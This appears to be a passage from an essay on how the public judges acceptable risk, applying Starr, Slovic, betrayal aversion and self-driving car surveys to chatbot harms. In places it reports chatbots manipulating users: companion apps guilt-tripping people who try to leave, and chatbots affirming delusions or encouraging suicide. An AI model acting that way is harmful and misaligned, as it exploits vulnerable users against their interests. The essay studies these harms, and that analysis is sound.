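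They also doubted that accident records could reveal people's preferences, because the records show actual risks and people choose according to the risks they perceive. Those choices are often poorly informed and made for reasons other than risk. Car travel, for instance, spread as driving became safer, but rising incomes may also explain the growth.

More than a billion people use chatbots, which by Starr's reasoning means they have accepted the risk. But nobody has measured that risk, so users can hardly have weighed it against the benefit. Starr's factor of 1,000 for voluntary risks would also be absurd as a rule, because applying it to HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would let a company expose willing users to a 1 in 10 chance of death every year. HSE's limit for workers is only ten times its limit for the public.

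### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Some participants rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. Everyone then stated how much safer each item would need to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They also scored each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily.

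The nine scores tended to move together in two groups. One group, which the researchers called dread risk, covered hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other, unknown risk, covered hazards that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. Participants judged about half of the current risks to be too high. They also allowed somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, which gave some support to Starr's general idea.

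Slovic extended this work in a 1987 article in Science. Dread better predicted which hazards people wanted the government to regulate strictly. League members had ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic also argued that people read some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, but a minor reactor accident can make people think nobody has the technology under control.

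In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of risks had barely changed, and dread and uncertainty still explained it. But participants now called 66% of the risks acceptable, compared with 40% in 1978, and they no longer allowed more risk from more beneficial activities. Evidently, people can think a product is dangerous and still tolerate it. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk, whereas they wanted cars, which they thought less risky, to be five to eight times safer.

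A more basic objection is that most of these studies average everyone's scores for each hazard before looking for patterns, which removes the disagreements between people. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calculates that the method explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and even less of the variation in what people accept. A study in Santiago, Chile, *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, confirmed that the dimensions explain less once researchers stop averaging. The two groups of characteristics also aren't fixed. *Public Health Crisis as a Stress Test* covered COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third group for half of these. The dimensions may therefore help predict which products will worry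 a population, but they are a poor guide to what any one person will accept.

### Where chatbots fall on the scales

The table uses Fox-Glassman and Weber's average scores for alcohol and nuclear power as reference points. The last column is a judgement, not survey data.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Alcohol | Nuclear power | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 1.6 | 5.1 | Low for most adults, higher for children, high for a stranger whom a user attacks |
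| Immediate to delayed | 4.9 | 4.4 | Fairly high, since dependence and delusions can take weeks to develop |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.3 | 3.6 | High |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.0 | 2.5 | High, since nobody has a rate of harm |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 5.6 | 2.2 | Middling, since a user can close the app but not change how it behaves |
| New to old | 6.2 | 3.7 | Very low |
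| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 2.2 | 6.0 | Low |
| Common to dreaded | 2.1 | 5.3 | Low for homework, high for a child's suicide |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 4.0 | 5.7 | Low for most failures, higher in a crisis |

Chatbots score high on unknown risk, probably higher than nuclear power does now. Users can still name many of the dangers. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, participants identified a wide range of risks, though even competent users could be unaware of harm in how companies develop the tools. People also worry about control. In one online post analysed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a user who had repeatedly failed to "reach a human" feared a future at the mercy of "apathetic AI agents".

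How much people dread a chatbot depends on its use. Few people dread one that suggests recipes, but many would dread one that encourages a child to die. If Slovic is right about dread, the public should tolerate general chatbots fairly well and demand strict rules for companion chatbots that appeal to children. If he is also right about signals, one such death will alarm people far more than a death from a familiar cause, because it suggests that the company does not understand its own product.

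### Whether using a chatbot is voluntary

An adult who downloads a chatbot to write emails uses it voluntarily in Starr's sense, because they can judge by their own values whether it is worth having. Their use is less clearly voluntary if their employer requires it or if the chatbot appears unasked in a search engine.

A child's choice to use a chatbot is even less voluntary than an adult's. A 13-year-old may start the conversation, but a parent or school may have set up the account, and neither the child nor the parent is likely to know what the conversation might turn into after three months. It would be odd to treat the risk as voluntary because the child enjoys the product. But a 17-year-old who looks up the side effects of a medicine is making much the same choice as an adult, so age alone does not determine whether a risk is voluntary.

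A person in a suicidal crisis may deliberately choose to confide in a chatbot, perhaps because it is free, private and available at 3 a.m., but may be unable to judge whether the conversation is helping. Starting the conversation can therefore be voluntary even when continuing it is not, and most of the alleged harm comes from continuing. A delusional user has the added difficulty that the chatbot may be affirming the belief that makes the conversation seem worthwhile.

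Design can also make it harder for users to choose to stop. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes in six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot answered about two in five with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased the amount people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Staying because they are annoyed does not show that users accept the risk.

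A regulator who wanted to give weight to consent could treat it as a matter of degree. An adult's consent to a first conversation about a cover letter deserves considerable deference, but a teenager's consent deserves very little in the fourth hour of a conversation they have tried twice to leave.

### Products that turn on the people they protect

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff called this betrayal aversion in a 2003 paper. In their experiments, people assigned heavier punishments and felt worse when the culprit had a duty to prevent the harm than when someone else did the same thing. They reacted similarly to safety products that caused the harm they were meant to prevent.

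In one experiment, people chose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Most people preferred the first car, even though the second was nearly twice as safe. When the same small extra risk came from something other than the safety device, most people chose the safer option.

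Gershoff and Koehler (2011) found in *Safety First?* that people's reluctance to choose a safer product that might betray them weakened when the product failed to act, when they saw the risks in a picture, and when they chose for somebody else. By analogy, people might be angrier with a chatbot that encourages suicide than with one that omits a helpline number, even if both failures led to the same number of deaths. A parent or regulator, who chooses for somebody else, might also be more willing than a user to accept the safer product despite the possible betrayal.

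People seem to mind being betrayed by another person, apart from any loss it causes them. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues offered people gambles with identical odds and payoffs, and found them generally less willing to gamble when the outcome depended on another player's trustworthiness than when a chance device decided it. A chatbot is neither a person nor a chance device, so it is unclear which reaction it would provoke. Someone who thinks of it as a friend may well feel betrayed by a failure that someone who thinks of it as a search engine may see only as a malfunction.

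Betrayal aversion probably applies to a chatbot a company offers for emotional support, because the company has invited people to rely on it when they are vulnerable. It probably also applies to a version made for teenagers and to parental alerts that fail to arrive. A general chatbot that gives bad advice about a medicine is a weaker case, unless the company has promoted it for health questions. Marketing may therefore affect tolerance as much as design does. A company that promises protection may attract more users but also provoke more anger when the product fails.

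Scholars dispute whether this reaction is a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats it as a moral rule of thumb that goes wrong, since it leads people to choose a higher chance of death. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagree with him in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. The punishments are easier to defend than the choice of car. A company that breaks a promise of protection has wronged its customers in a way that a careless stranger has not, and heavier penalties give it a reason to keep such promises. But refusing a chatbot that would save ten people because it might betray one of them harms the other nine.

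### What people demand of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-studied parallel, because researchers can compare how safe people say they should be with a crash record. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in Risk Analysis, surveyed 499 people, giving different respondents different accident rates and asking whether they would accept them. The answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before people found the risk tolerable. For half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable, the risk would have to be about a hundredth of the current risk.

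Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in three studies with 4,566 participants that people demand extreme levels of safety from self-driving cars. One reason was that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving. Another was a general distrust of algorithms.

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, appears to have met the lower of the two demands. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. That makes the cars nearly seven times as safe as human drivers on this measure. In February 2026 Waymo reported a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, which would make the cars ten times as safe, still far short of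 a hundred times. Even 127 million miles is too few to compare deaths, because at the national average human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

Stated attitudes toward self-driving cars have lagged behind their use. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten were afraid to. A year later Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Both findings can hold because the riders are a small minority in a few cities, and most of the people surveyed had probably never tried such a car. A survey alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting that people will refuse a product. Ridership is also weak evidence that the public has accepted the risk, since pedestrians and other drivers face it without having chosen to ride.

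The public can also stop tolerating a risk after a single event. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators accused the company of withholding information about the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Cruise's conduct after the crash probably reduced public tolerance as much as the crash did. This fits HSE's account of tolerable risk, in which people tolerate a risk only while they trust someone to control it.

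### Safer than whom?

Even for cars, people disagree about the baseline. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A critic could reply that a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and so might not have hurt the child at all.

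Human drivers provide a rough safety standard for self-driving cars, but chatbots have no such standard. In the earlier hypothetical example of counterfactual harm, 25 in 10,000 suicidal people died within a year if they talked to nobody, 15 if they talked to a friend and 13 if they saw a therapist. If the public demanded that a chatbot be five times as safe as the alternative, the limit per 10,000 users would be 5 deaths compared with talking to nobody, 3 compared with a friend and 2.6 compared with a therapist.

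None of these targets is realistic. A driver, human or computer, controls most of the danger on a journey, so a much better driver can remove most of it. But a suicidal person's danger comes largely from illness and circumstances, which no conversation fully controls. To be five times as safe as talking to nobody, the chatbot would have to prevent 80% of the deaths, whereas the therapist in the example prevents about half. Such a target makes more sense for the harm the chatbot adds, such as how often it encourages suicide, than for total deaths.

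### What surveys find about chatbots

Most surveys ask about AI in general. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults in October 2025. It describes opinions as mixed, with people seeing both risks and benefits, and found little change since its 2022 survey.

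In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question included this tradeoff, the result is more informative than asking simply whether AI needs rules. But the question did not mention losing a product that people already use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that AI ranks low when people compare it with other public issues, which leaves more of the decision to politicians and lobbyists.

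Opinions on use by minors vary with the purpose, much as the dread scale would predict. Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. Most parents accepted their teenager using a chatbot to look up information, but only 18% accepted it for emotional support or advice, and 58% did not. Of the teenagers, 12% said they had received emotional support from a chatbot. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers earlier that year, 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once, a higher share mostly because that survey's question was much broader.

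Wording is also a problem when surveys measure risk. *LLMs for health* (2026) asked people how much they agreed with statements such as that a chatbot "could leak private information", and separately whether they would be willing to use it in a given situation. Asking separately is sensible because someone can agree that a risk exists and still accept it. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which perceived benefits predicted people's overall judgements of AI much more strongly than perceived risks did. Together, the two explained more than 96% of the variation in those judgements between AI scenarios. If the analysis used average ratings, as the older studies did, that figure would probably be much lower for individual answers.

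Neither Pew nor Gallup told people how large any risk was, so their surveys can't be used to work out what level the public would tolerate. A researcher could use Liu and colleagues' method to estimate it, telling one group that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations, another group 1 in 100,000, and so on, then finding the rate at which half the people would still allow the chatbot. The researcher could also vary the user's age and the alternative source of help to measure how much each matters.

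### Should public tolerance set the standard?

The public's tolerance of a risk does not show that the risk should be tolerated. Smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated it among the riskiest of the 30 activities, yet on average they considered its risk roughly acceptable. Few public health officials would take that as a reason not to act against smoking.

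There is still a good case for giving the public's view great weight. The people who face the risk have the strongest claim to decide whether it is worth running. Their reactions also reflect things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether victims had a choice and whether someone else profited. Expertise cannot settle how to weigh different harms either. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. The first treats disabling one person for a year as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, while the second treats them as equal. A chatbot regulator would face the same choice when weighing one long psychotic episode against many bad evenings, and a psychiatrist has no special authority to make it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes lay opinion as especially important early in a technology's development,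 even though laypeople may have a limited and fragmented understanding of its effects.

An argument against basing safety rules on public reactions is that doing so can lead to more deaths. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers and to new technologies, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. For chatbots, this could mean strict rules against rare, shocking replies and almost none to protect an adult who uses a chatbot every night and is slowly losing touch with other people. Demanding near-perfection can also delay useful technology. Kalra and Groves of RAND (2017) estimated that allowing self-driving cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones. That argument applies to chatbots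 only if they already do more good than harm, which nobody has established.

Companies can also influence what people tolerate. Advertising can make a product familiar before people understand it, and Starr warned that authorities and dogma could distort public acceptance of risk. If a regulator allowed whatever the public had grown used to, companies with effective marketing would help set the standard.

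The most serious objection to letting the public decide which chatbot risks to tolerate is that the majority would be deciding about other people's risk. Most users want help with writing or recipes and will never confide in a chatbot during a crisis, so they could vote to tolerate a danger that falls almost entirely on a small minority, or to ban something that minority relies on. It would be reasonable to let the public decide how much worse a child's death is than an adult's, or how much inconvenience a safeguard may cause, if people see the best available figures first and a limit on individual risk protects those in most danger. A regulator should also consult people who have been through a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode, some of whom may be more willing than others to keep chatbots available.
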